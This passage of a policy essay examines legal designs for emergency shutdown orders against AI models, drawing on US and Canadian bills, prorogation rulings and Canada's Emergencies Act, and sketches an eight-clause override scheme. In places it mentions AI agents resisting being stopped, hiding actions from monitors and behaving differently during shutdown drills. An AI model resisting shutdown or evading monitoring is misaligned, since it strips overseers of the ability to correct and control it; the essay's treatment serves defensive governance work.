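A legislature can require companies to keep the ability to shut down a system even if the government never orders them to use it. H.R. 9917 would do this for the companies it covers. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. It would also have imposed shutdown duties on some operators of large computing clusters. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

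Because a shutdown can itself be dangerous, S.B. 1047 would have required developers to describe in advance when they would order one and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez would go further by placing a duty on every company that controls a site where a stop might be needed and requiring an agreed plan before deployment.

Relying on goodwill would be cheaper, but companies could refuse to help. Security firms, internet providers and the organisations that register website names worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant said later that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An AI company might be even less willing to cooperate if it stood to lose customers from a shutdown.

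Newer American bills could help define what companies must be able to do. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). Members of Congress introduced the bill in September 2026, shortly before the AI Emergency Button Act.

Controls built into chips could reach systems whose operators refuse to cooperate, but they are much less ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated data-centre-level technology for monitoring or restricting AI as highly ready, but gave chip-based and software-based controls their lowest rating, meaning even working prototypes were lacking. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous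 AI development, so they had no obvious reason to understate what was possible.

Some proposed chips would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. They would shut down by default, so nobody would need to order it. But a fault in the renewal system could shut down computers whose operators had done nothing wrong, and an official could stop a company by failing to renew its authorisation. An authority that decided every month whether a company could keep operating would be running a licensing system, which has little in common with a reserve power.

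### What drills could test

A company can have a shutdown control that works in the laboratory and still fail to use it properly on a Sunday night. Someone has to reach the right person, prove that the order is genuine, apply the control, get other companies to stop their parts and check the result. If each of these five steps works 95 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that the whole order works is:

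0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Raising each step to 99 per cent would increase the overall chance of success to about 95 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and real failures may not be independent, since one network outage could block both the telephone calls and the shutdown command. Testing only the switch is still insufficient, because the other steps can also fail.

The June order served as an unplanned drill, showing that a complete shutdown took Anthropic a little over four and a half hours and that the company could not separate users by nationality. A rehearsal could have revealed both facts without cutting off customers' access to the models.

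Most drills would not need to interrupt a live service. Companies could practise a full shutdown on a copy of the system and test the real controls on a small share of traffic at a quiet hour. They should record how long each stop took, which agents kept running and whether the logs survived. They would also have to practise restarting safely.

The people who hold the power need practice as well. A three-member panel could receive a fictional case twice a year, meet by telephone and write a decision within two hours. Some cases should contain weak evidence, so that members practise refusing an order as well as issuing one. Canada could run similar exercises privately for governors general, using a fictional House of Commons in which no party has a majority. The exercises would not show how a real prime minister would react, but a governor general would at least have practised making such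 a decision.

Drills also create risks. Anyone who can imitate an official order might be able to shut down a rival's service, so Perez argues that companies must authenticate the command and check that the sender has authority to give it. The agent should have no role in validating the command and no access to the mechanism that enforces it. Perez found only two incidents that involved resistance to being stopped. Even so, a successful drill would be imperfect evidence that a real shutdown would work, because a capable agent might behave differently in a rehearsal.

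Officials could also use drills to harass a company they disliked. A fixed calendar would make that harder, as would a random draw in which every covered company had the same chance of selection.

Customers need to take part too. McEachran advises organisations to have a plan for an AI shutdown, and Perez would make hospitals, banks and utilities responsible for maintaining a minimum service during one. A hospital might have to show that it could still triage patients without AI, even if more slowly. An official who knows that hospitals can manage for a day will find it easier to stop a dangerous model, and a threat to stop it will be more credible.

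### Copies and models abroad

Even a well-rehearsed stop order against a company cannot shut down copies made from published or stolen weights. A government could order the websites that distribute models to remove the files, which would slow new downloads but not affect copies already downloaded. Perez found no instrument aimed at those websites.

Serving a large model to many users takes a lot of computing power, so cloud providers could still limit some operations. Smaller operations would be harder to find. Barnett and colleagues gave controls on consumer computers their lowest readiness rating and warned that the spread of powerful models "could make control of models impossible". An emergency override for a company's newest model may therefore lose much of its value once similar open models appear, even if every drill succeeds.

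The British government rejected an emergency shutdown power mainly because the same models would remain available abroad. On 11 September, the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*).

The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also doubted the idea because he thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure. Britain is especially exposed because it has no developer of general-purpose models and, as Smith puts it, depends on American and Chinese ones. Kelly reports a related objection, that a switch would solve only half the problem while British firms relied heavily on foreign technology.

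Supporters had already argued for a more limited purpose. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel presented the amendment as protection for Britain's critical infrastructure and cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning. Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that regulators lacked flexible means of disconnecting an out-of-control system, according to hronika.info's Russian-language report *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (2026). Chronicle's *Lords call for AI 'kill switch' powers in UK* reports that supporters also called the proposed power a "vital safety net".

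Which side is right depends mainly on where the system runs. If criminals abroad use a foreign-hosted model to attack British hospitals, a British order will not stop them and might take the same model away from the hospitals' defenders. But if an agent is out of control in a data centre near London, Britain may be better placed than any other country to stop it, wherever the developer is based. A domestic order could also disconnect a faulty foreign model from a British power company's systems.

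The government's argument is therefore a good reason not to promise the public that a switch would protect them from AI in general, but a weak reason to reject a power over systems running in Britain or connected to its essential services. Three days before the rejection, however, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was exploring narrower action on national security risks.

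A country that hosts the leading models has much greater reach, but using that reach can drive foreign customers away. The June order cut off allied institutions along with everyone else abroad. Lawfare describes a proposed EU law that would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. Services at the highest level would have to be free from interference by countries outside the EU, and government agencies would have to choose a level that suits the sensitivity of their work.

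Europeans worried about American control of data long before the June order, which made those worries more urgent. Still, if European agencies move to services outside American control, a future American order will reach fewer of them. Whoever holds an override should keep a current list of the systems they can stop, the companies they must call and the important copies they cannot reach. The legislature should see that list regularly, though parts would have to stay secret because they would show attackers where to run a model.

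## How an order is reviewed and ended

A stop order that reaches every copy of a model can still be a mistake, so someone must be able to review and reverse it. Politicians and voters have traditionally done this for the reserve powers, and judges have recently taken a small part. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 shows what happens when a legislature writes down the whole process in advance.

### A successor who answers for the refusal

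A minister has to answer to the House even for the governor general's refusal, which no minister advised. Traditionally, the incoming prime minister takes responsibility for the refusal by accepting office, as if he or she had advised it. If nobody will take office on those terms, the governor general has to give way.

Robert Peel accepted this responsibility in Britain in 1834, after King William IV removed Lord Melbourne's government. Peel was in Italy and had no part in the decision, but he agreed that becoming prime minister made him answerable for it. He called an election and gained seats, but not a majority. After repeated defeats in the House of Commons, he resigned in April 1835, and the king had to take Melbourne back.

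Meighen was in much the same position in 1926, since he had to answer for a refusal he had not advised. The doctrine partly protected Byng, because King could blame Meighen instead.

It worked less well as a way of judging Byng's refusal. The House defeated Meighen's government over his use of acting ministers and never voted on whether Byng had been right. The voters also had other issues to consider.

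The nearest equivalent to Meighen, the new prime minister, would be the minister who has to adopt a panel's stop order to keep it from lapsing. For the parallel to hold, the minister would have to defend the order in the House as a personal decision and could not answer criticism by pointing to the experts. A minister who had never wanted the order might refuse to adopt it, which would be a useful check on the panel. But a majority government would rarely lose a vote over an order it had adopted, however weak the evidence, so the company would also need a judge to review the order.

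### What judges will review about a prorogation

In 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament for five weeks, shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union. The UK Supreme Court (2019) held that such advice is unlawful if, without reasonable justification, it stops Parliament from doing its constitutional work. The court based this limit on Parliament's right to make laws and to hold the government to account.

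All eleven judges ruled against Johnson. In *Miller, Regina (on the Application of) v The Prime Minister*, they wrote that the evidence did not show "any reason – let alone a good reason" for closing Parliament for so long. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2019) records that the court quashed the order, so in law the prorogation had never happened. The court ruled on 24 September, five days after the hearing ended and with nearly three of the planned five weeks left.

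In the ruling, the judges said they would give prime ministers wide latitude over prorogation and intervene only when its effect was serious enough. They decided the case on the effect of Johnson's advice, so they did not need to determine his motive. They expressed no view on whether the Queen could have refused him. In 2022 the British Parliament barred courts from reviewing a dissolution, though not a prorogation.

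A Canadian judge faced a similar request in 2025. On 6 January Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once the Liberals had chosen a new leader, and on his advice the governor general prorogued Parliament until 24 March. The main opposition parties had promised to vote against the government at the first opportunity. Two citizens challenged the prorogation in court on 8 January. The Federal Court ruled on 6 March in *MacKinnon v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), and each side won part of the argument.

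The government argued that courts had no role because legally the governor general prorogues Parliament and the prime minister only gives advice. Chief Justice Paul Crampton disagreed, holding that the possibility of a governor general one day refusing the advice did not prevent courts from reviewing it. No Canadian governor general is known to have refused advice to prorogue, so in practice the prime minister's advice closed Parliament. The same reasoning would apply to an AI override, since a formal safeguard that has never been used is a poor substitute for review by a judge.

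The challengers still lost. They could not show when a confidence vote would have taken place without the prorogation, and they conceded that the government had the confidence of the House. A motion of no confidence had failed by 180 votes to 152 on 9 December. The New Democrats did not promise a motion of their own until 20 December, after members had left for Christmas.

Some of Trudeau's reasons concerned Parliament, which he described as paralysed after months of dispute over government documents, and others concerned the Liberal Party's need for a new leader. Crampton called the circumstances "troubling" but could not separate the party reasons from the rest, so he did not decide whether party reasons were improper. An official who gives a respectable reason alongside a doubtful one may therefore be fairly safe from being overruled in court. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also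 came with several reasons. A law on stop orders could require the stated legal ground to justify the order on its own.

Crampton also listed questions that a court should not answer, including whether Parliament was paralysed and whether an election would have been better. He would not decide whether 77 days was too long, although he accepted that a prorogation's length could help to show its purpose. Only one prorogation in the previous 60 years had lasted longer, but there was no objective standard for how many weeks were reasonable. The prime minister did not have to give reasons, though silence might make a challenger's case easier to prove.

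The political scientist Emmett Macfarlane, quoted in National Magazine's *Federal court dismisses prorogation challenge but opens the door to future attempts*, thinks courts are "not well equipped to deal with the unwritten constitution". Crampton's ruling gives that view some support, since he went no further where he had no legal standards to apply. For an AI override, a legislature can write such standards into the statute.

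Crampton's ruling may not be final. In *MacKinnon v. Canada (Attorney General)*, the Federal Court of Appeal agreed to hear the challengers' appeal even though the dispute was moot (Mactavish, 2026). The governor general had dissolved that Parliament before they filed the appeal. Prorogations last about 40 days on average, so a dispute over one would nearly always become moot before an appeal court could hear it. A short stop order would likewise escape review unless the law allowed judges to rule after it had ended.

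In both cases the Crown had followed the advice it was given, so neither court had to review a refusal like Byng's. The reserve power to refuse an election therefore remains largely a matter for politicians.

### The Emergencies Act, step by step

The Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act, which had let cabinets govern by decree and detain people without trial. The newer law covers four kinds of emergency, each with its own time limit. For a public order emergency, it works as follows:

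1. The cabinet may declare an emergency if it has reasonable grounds to believe that one exists and requires special temporary measures. There must be a threat to Canada's security, as a separate law on the intelligence service defines it. The situation must also be a national emergency that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The cabinet must consult the provinces affected.
2. The declaration takes effect immediately, but within seven sitting days the government must ask both houses of Parliament to confirm it and give them its reasons in writing. If either house votes against it, the emergency ends.
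3. The declaration expires after 30 days unless the cabinet extends it and both houses again agree. Ten senators or 20 members of the House of Commons can force an earlier vote on ending it.
4. A committee drawn from both houses reviews how the government uses its powers.
5. Within 60 days of the end of the emergency, the cabinet must set up an inquiry. The inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the end.

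No government used the Act for 34 years. In January 2022, protesters against pandemic rules and Trudeau's government filled downtown Ottawa with trucks and stayed for about three weeks. Others blocked border crossings, including those at Windsor, Ontario, and Coutts, Alberta. According to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), the cabinet declared a public order emergency on 14 February. It banned certain public assemblies and directed banks to freeze assets.

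The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked it two days later, while the Senate was still debating. The emergency had lasted nine days, so it never reached the 30-day limit, and the review committee did not meet until March.

Judge Paul Rouleau led the compulsory inquiry and reported in February 2023, just within the deadline. He reluctantly concluded that the government had met the Act's very high standard, and he accepted that reasonable people looking at the same facts could disagree.

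In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency and that the declaration was unreasonable. On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) unanimously dismissed the government's appeal. It held that the cabinet had not shown reasonable grounds to believe either that there was a threat to national security or that existing laws could not resolve the situation.

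The court also found that two of the emergency measures breached the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The ban on assemblies criminalized people who had joined a protest without breaching the peace. The financial order required banks to disclose the property of listed people without a warrant or a proper procedure.

### Why the judges disagreed with Rouleau

Much of the disagreement was over what counts as serious violence, which the government had to show. Paul Daly, a law professor who assisted one of the challengers, sets out the court's reasoning in *Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026). The government argued that blocking a border crossing did as much harm as damaging it. The judges answered that on this view almost any blockade of a railway or pipeline could become a national emergency. They wanted evidence of bodily harm or real destruction, and found very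 little apart from a store of weapons at Coutts.

The judges also criticised the cabinet for not seeking better evidence. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service had advised that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a threat to Canada's security. The cabinet did not have to accept that advice. But a memorandum to Trudeau promised a more detailed threat assessment, and the government's most senior official later testified that nobody had provided one in writing.

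The government complained of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press. It argued that judges should ask only whether the cabinet had acted reasonably on what it knew, and that a stricter test would hamper governments in future crises. Judging the cabinet on what it knew is the right test, but the complaint about hindsight is not very convincing here, because the threat assessment was already missing on 14 February and police had reopened the bridge at Windsor the night before without emergency powers.

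On 22 October, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026). Written arguments are due between February and May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date. The final ruling will therefore come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

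### Whether the Act is a better model than the reserve powers

The best argument for the Emergencies Act is that it gave judges definite standards to apply. Crampton could not say whether 77 days was too long for a prorogation. The Act, by contrast, sets out what the cabinet must believe, requires written reasons, and limits the emergency to 30 days.

The inquiry also helped by producing evidence that judges could use. The government argued that the court should consider only what had formally reached the governor general, because she, acting in council, was the legal decision-maker. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this because, apart from a few reserve powers, she has to accept the cabinet's advice. An American court reviewing the June order would likewise have needed to see the government's risk assessment, whichever office had made it.

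The Act was used only once in 34 years, which also suggests that a statute can keep an emergency power rare, although Canada may simply have had few emergencies that called for it. Lawfare presents the 2026 judgment as a notable exception to an international drift towards government by emergency decree.

The first objection to the Act is that the House approved a declaration that two courts later found unlawful. Members were deciding whether they supported the government's response, and most were not weighing legal definitions. The courts did examine the law, but their first ruling came nearly two years after the banks had unfrozen the accounts. Voters responded to Byng's refusal within months, in the 1926 election, but they were choosing a government rather than ruling on whether the refusal was lawful.

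The Act also gives the power to the cabinet, which was one of the targets of the protests in 2022, whereas a governor general would have had less at stake. A precise definition can also exclude a danger its drafters did not foresee. If the judges are right, a blockade could do enormous economic damage without qualifying as a public order emergency. Parliament may have intended that in 1988, but legislators who want economic losses to trigger a stop order need to say so explicitly, as H.R. 9917 does.

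The Act is a better model than the reserve powers for reviewing and ending an order. Its main faults are who holds the power and how slowly courts review its use, and a legislature can correct both. The vagueness of the reserve powers is harder to correct, because people would still have to agree on what the customs require. A law on stop orders would have to put each order before a judge within days, because a ruling two years later would be useless to a company whose customers had left.

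A judge reviewing an order that quickly could not decide every technical question. The judge would only need to ask whether the holder had evidence for each part of the trigger, whether a narrower order would have worked, and whether the holder had skipped an obvious test despite having time to run it. A fuller hearing could follow, even after the order had ended.

### Appeals under H.R. 9917

H.R. 9917, the U.S. Congress bill, provides two ways to challenge an order. The quicker one is to ask the secretary of homeland security, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The secretary has five days to decide, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer in that time.

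Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company files its request at noon on Wednesday, when its 48 hours run out, and hears nothing. By the following Monday it has lost, without a hearing or any explanation of why its evidence fell short, so a strong case could be rejected because an overworked official never read it.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal is defensible, because otherwise a company could restart a dangerous system just by appealing. But under the rule on silence, the secretary has no reason to answer. It would be fairer to end the order if the secretary missed the deadline, or at least to send the case to a judge automatically.

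The company's other option is the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The bill doesn't require the company to go to the secretary first, or prevent the court from suspending the order while it considers the case, as American appeals courts can ordinarily do with agency decisions. In a serious dispute, the company's lawyers would probably go straight to court. But the bill gives the court no deadline. Even with an expedited hearing, MacKinnon took 57 days from filing to judgment, about three times as long as the June order lasted.

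The bill gives a right of appeal to the company that received the order, but not to its customers. A hospital that lost access to the model would have to rely on the company or find another legal route. The company may not argue the hospital's case well, especially if it is negotiating with the government about future products.

The secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not call for a vote. The secretary could not fine a company for defying an order without first giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The company would have no such right to be heard about a shutdown, which might cost it far more than a $20 million fine.

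H.R. 9917 requires officials to verify, by audit or inspection, that the company has carried out the order, but not to check later whether the fault remains. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no test for restarting, so a shutdown could continue for months because nobody had decided to end it.

### Evidence and stages for a restart

Perez found no AI law or standard that fully explains when a stopped system may resume, even though the government restored Anthropic's models in stages and after seeing new evidence. A restart rule would put such a process in writing, so a company would not have to learn the conditions by negotiating with officials while losing customers.

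The order should state what went wrong and what result would end it. If the problem was a jailbreak, an independent tester could repeat the original requests and try variations. If the holder then discovered a different danger, it would need to issue a new order with its own evidence. Otherwise officials could keep changing the conditions for ending the first order, and a company that had fixed its safeguards might still have to answer questions about foreign spies.

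The required result needs careful wording. Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, which sounds almost complete. But suppose that a filter blocks exactly 99 per cent of attempts, and that an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The attacker would succeed about 63 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close an account after the first few failures, so the true risk could be much lower. The test should therefore cover the whole defence, including how quickly the company notices repeated attempts.

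The standard also has to be achievable, since a rule requiring perfect resistance to jailbreaks would turn a temporary order into a permanent ban. As with the trigger, a reasonable test would compare the model with others already on the market. If legislators want to ban a whole class of models, they should pass a law to do so.

Restarting in stages would reduce the harm from a wrong decision. Officials could apply the graduated measures in H.R. 9917 in reverse. An AI agent that had escaped control could first run in a closed environment, then serve customers without access to email or payments, and regain those tools only after a period without trouble. A failure at one stage should return the system to the previous stage, not automatically shut it down completely.

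Some users should regain access before others. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records loses a lot from a shutdown and may contribute little to the danger that prompted it. Security teams may need the model to fix weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. But an early-access list lets officials favour particular users, so the law should base eligibility on the type of use and allow anyone left off the list to apply.

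### Deadlines

If nobody acts by the deadline, H.R. 9917 leaves the order in force, whereas the Emergencies Act ends the emergency. The Emergencies Act's approach is better for stop orders, because whoever holds the override power can gather evidence and should have to keep justifying the shutdown. The company would still have to submit its fix for testing, since it knows most about the system.

If an order expires automatically, a dangerous model could return to service because an official missed a deadline or a tester fell ill. One solution would be to have a full shutdown automatically replaced, when it expires, by a restriction that keeps the dangerous ability disabled for a few more days. The holder would then have time to seek a renewal, while most customers would have a working product.

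Renewals need their own limits, because a holder who could renew a three-day order indefinitely would in effect have a permanent power. Each renewal should require new evidence, or at least an explanation of why testing has not finished, and later renewals should need approval from someone other than the holder. The Emergencies Act gives that role to both houses of Parliament. Legislators can decide whether the country should keep accepting the disruption of a long shutdown, even if they can't easily judge a technical report.

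If an order always lapsed after two weeks, a company could deliberately withhold its records until then. The law could pause the two-week limit for as long as the company failed to provide information that the holder had properly requested, and a judge could settle disputes over whether a request was proper.

### Compensation for error

The UK Supreme Court could treat the 2019 prorogation as if it had never happened, and Parliament lost only some of its time. A judge who cancels a stop order can restore access to a model but cannot undo a week of cancelled hospital appointments. Financial compensation is an imperfect remedy for such losses, but it is often the only one available.

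The Emergencies Act provides for reasonable compensation to people who suffer loss, injury or damage because of what the government does under it. They do not have to prove that the government acted unlawfully. H.R. 9917 has no compensation clause.

In the earlier example of 100 stop orders, fully compensating everyone for the 99 unnecessary ones would cost $49.5 billion, almost as much as the $50 billion attack that the remaining order prevented. The shutdowns would cause these losses no matter who paid, but a bill that large would strongly discourage the holder from ever acting. With no compensation, the holder could ignore losses that fell on other people.

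The law has to define which errors entitle a company to compensation. An order that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and compensating the company for it would judge the holder by hindsight. The company should receive compensation if the holder lacked evidence for the trigger, made the order much wider than necessary, or kept it in force after the model had met the restart conditions. A company that concealed test results should receive nothing.

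Customers deserve easier terms for compensation, because they did not build the model and could not have fixed it. Even when the order was lawful, the government could pay their direct costs, such as temporary staff or a replacement service, up to a fixed limit. It should not cover speculative losses like a missed share sale. One objection is that taxpayers would be subsidising businesses that had failed to arrange a backup. The limit could therefore be lower for businesses that had ignored a legal duty to keep one.

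The money should come from general public funds, not the holder's own budget. Otherwise a panel with a small budget might leave a dangerous model running because it could not afford to pay for a mistaken order.

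## A Canadian AI override worked through

Canada has no law written for stopping a frontier AI model. A bill introduced in 2022 would have created that power but never passed. Another, now before the House of Commons, would set up a digital regulator with little authority over the models.

### The stop power that never became law

The 2022 bill, C-27, included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a minister could have ordered anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to stop using it or offering it to others. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system created "a serious risk of imminent harm", and could have filed the order in the Federal Court to make it enforceable.

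That trigger was loose. Harm included physical or psychological injury, damage to property and economic loss to an individual, but the act did not define serious harm. It also left the definition of high-impact systems to regulations. The Library of Parliament describes no expiry date, parliamentary vote or test for restarting.

The minister could have delegated the power to an AI and data commissioner, a senior official the minister would choose. *Federal Government Proposes New Law*, a briefing from the law firm Blakes, points out that the commissioner would have worked inside the industry ministry, whereas Canada's privacy commissioner is independent of the government.

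The bill died in January 2025, when Trudeau prorogued Parliament. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, has promised not to reintroduce it, as Osman (2026) reports in *Solomon says new laws will address Canada’s AI trust deficit*. He is keeping a voluntary code for AI companies, which 46 firms have signed.

His advisers disagree about what should come next. *Canada's AI task force is split on how to deal with the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2026) quotes one who thought it was too late for Canadian rules to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate their future uses. Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's electronic intelligence agency, wanted developers to report "critical incidents and near-misses". Whoever held an override would need those reports, even if Parliament passed no other rule for AI developers.

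### What Bill C-34 would allow

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, two days before the US order against Anthropic. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to oversee large social media services and AI chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action has not kept pace with online harms. That argument is in tension with Solomon's decision to keep relying on a voluntary code for AI developers.

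Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that the public can reach through a website or app, that converses like a human, and that could simulate a lasting relationship with a user. This definition probably covers the main general-purpose chatbots but not an AI agent sold to businesses through a programming interface.

The chatbot duties mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users. For example, a company would have to reduce the risk of its chatbot encouraging suicide, inciting violence or posing as a doctor. A chatbot that taught a terrorist how to blow up a substation could also break the rules, because harmful content includes training for terrorism. But an agent that broke into the substation's computers by itself would not be communicating harmful content. Hacking is not a category of harmful content either, so the Commission probably could not have acted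 on the Fable jailbreak.

The bill has no section on suspending a service. If the Commission reasonably believes a company has broken the act, it may order the company to take, or refrain from taking, "any measure to ensure compliance". The Commission could argue that this lets it order a chatbot withdrawn until its safeguards work. A court would probably expect clearer wording before letting an agency shut down a service that millions of people use, and the argument fails if the company has broken no rule.

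C-34 does let the Commission act before it reaches a decision in one situation. When it accepts a complaint about child sexual abuse material or intimate images shared without consent on social media, it must order the service to hide the content while it investigates. That is sensible for a single image, because hiding it by mistake does very little harm. A stop order needs stronger evidence than an accepted complaint, because suspending a model by mistake could do a great deal of harm.

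The Commission's penalties would be up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is higher, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Solomon called the Commission "a regulator with teeth" (McLauchlan, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*).

The Commission's independence is more doubtful. The cabinet would appoint three to five members for renewable terms of up to five years. It could remove them only for cause, but could suspend a member on full pay in "exceptional circumstances". Until three members were in office, the chairperson alone could use all the Commission's powers.

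The digital rights group OpenMedia told MPs that the Commission would have less structural independence than the privacy commissioner, according to Schuler's summary in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. The group asked for a full quorum, vetting of nominees by MPs from all parties, and written reasoning for orders. Conservative MP Rachael Thomas also saw "big questions" about the scope of the Commission's authority (Collins, 2026, *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*).

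By 5 December the House heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass. But a Conservative MP quoted in Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) said the government estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules and orders. The regulator may not be working before 2028, then.

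A federal cyber-security bill goes further in one respect. It would allow binding directions to companies in finance, energy, transport and telecommunications when a threat is imminent, according to myparliament.ca. Such a direction could plausibly make a power company disconnect an AI agent, but it would not make the developer stop the model.

### The Paris Call and the stability board

On 9 November 2026 Canada, five other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the title of a Global News article,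 *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, also questions how much it can achieve. The alerts could still be useful evidence for a stop order.

Prime Minister Mark Carney has since asked for more international coordination. He raised AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, on 17 November, but the Canadian account of the meeting included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* reported on 3 December that Carney and Solomon have been promoting a "global technology stability board".

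The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. It coordinates national financial regulators and makes recommendations, but cannot compel them to act. A technology board built the same way could warn Canada about a dangerous model, though Canada would still need its own law to act on the warning.

### Canadian orders and foreign companies

American companies run most of the frontier models that Canadians use, largely on computers outside Canada. A Canadian law can cover these companies easily enough. C-34 applies to anyone who operates a regulated service "through any means", as long as people in Canada can use it.

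Enforcement is harder if a company refuses to obey. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a firm's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. A US court could easily do the same to a Canadian stop order meant to apply worldwide.

An order limited to Canada is more likely to work. The large developers have Canadian customers and revenue to lose, so they would probably comply. They could also identify most Canadian accounts by location and billing address, which is much easier than the nationality checks the June order required. Some users would hide their location, and some Canadian businesses buy through an American parent company. These gaps matter little if the danger is a faulty agent inside a Canadian power company, but much more if criminals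 abroad are using the model to attack Canada.

Ottawa could also issue orders to organisations in Canada, such as a bank using the model or a cloud provider hosting it. However, according to McLauchlan, Solomon said that provincial regulators could make data-centre rules with "more legislative teeth". A federal order to cut a data centre's power might therefore lead to a constitutional dispute during an emergency.

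No Canadian law could keep a foreign model running. The June order cut off Canadian users along with everyone else, and Ottawa had no authority to restore their access.

### An illustrative design in eight clauses

The design below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Each clause is followed by the feature of the reserve powers that it copies or drops.

1. Holder: A panel of three issues orders, and two members may act by telephone. MPs from all parties vet the nominees, who each serve one seven-year term. The cabinet may remove a member only for cause, and no removal or suspension takes effect while an order is in force.
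   - Copies the non-partisan holder, but drops the prime minister's control over appointment and removal.

2. Trigger: Two members must find that a system resisted a shutdown or hid its actions from a monitor, that it escaped control in a way that could kill people or disrupt an essential service, or that independent tests confirmed both a failure of its safeguards and a dangerous ability that other available models lack. In the first two cases, behaviour that stays inside a controlled test does not count.
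   - Copies the preference for recorded facts over forecasts, but drops the freedom to recognise new exceptions.

3. Permitted orders: The panel may order a developer, cloud provider or essential service to slow a system in Canada, disable an ability, cut off a class of users or suspend the system. It must choose the narrowest order likely to work. On credible but unconfirmed evidence of a trigger, it may disable only one ability.
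   - Drops the simple choice between granting and refusing a request.

4. Reasons: Members sign their reasons before issuing an order. The company receives them with the order, and the public receives a summary within 24 hours. Any secret evidence goes to a judge and to parliamentarians with security clearance.
   - Drops the governor general's freedom to stay silent, as Jean did in 2008.

5. Minister and House: An order lapses after 72 hours unless a minister adopts it, and after ten days unless the House of Commons approves it. Prorogation and dissolution do not extend either deadline. A minister may issue an order that the panel has refused, but only in the minister's own name, with the panel's objections attached and the same ten-day limit.
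   - Copies the rule that an elected politician must answer for the decision, as Meighen did for Byng's refusal.

6. Expiry: If the minister refuses to adopt an order, it ends at the 72-hour deadline. If the House rejects it, it ends at once. If either misses the deadline, only the dangerous ability stays disabled, for four more days. An approved order lasts 30 days, and renewing it takes new evidence and another vote.
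   - Drops the open-ended effect of a refusal or dismissal.

7. Court review: A Federal Court judge reviews every order within five days, even if the company does not ask. The judge may narrow, suspend or cancel it, and may hear from customers. A lawyer with security clearance tests any secret evidence on the company's behalf.
   - Drops the rule that courts do not enforce conventions.

8. Restart: The order names the test result that will end it. An independent tester has 48 hours to examine the company's fix, and a newly discovered danger requires a new order.
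   - Has no real counterpart, since no rule decided in 1926 whether King should return once Meighen had failed.

The design keeps the panel separate from the Digital Safety Commission, whose members would want the cabinet to renew their terms and would constantly be deciding disputes over age limits and hate speech. A company could easily connect a stop order to one of those disputes. The panel could still borrow the Commission's inspectors and its power to demand documents.

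Under a majority government like the present one, the House vote would be a weak check, and the judge and the expiry dates would be the main limits.

The rule on prorogation stops a prime minister from avoiding the vote by closing Parliament and leaving an order in force for weeks. During an election campaign there would be no House to approve an order, so the panel would have to make a new decision in a long emergency. That is awkward, but safer than letting a caretaker government keep a company's product off the market until after voting day.

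### Why the governor general should not be the holder

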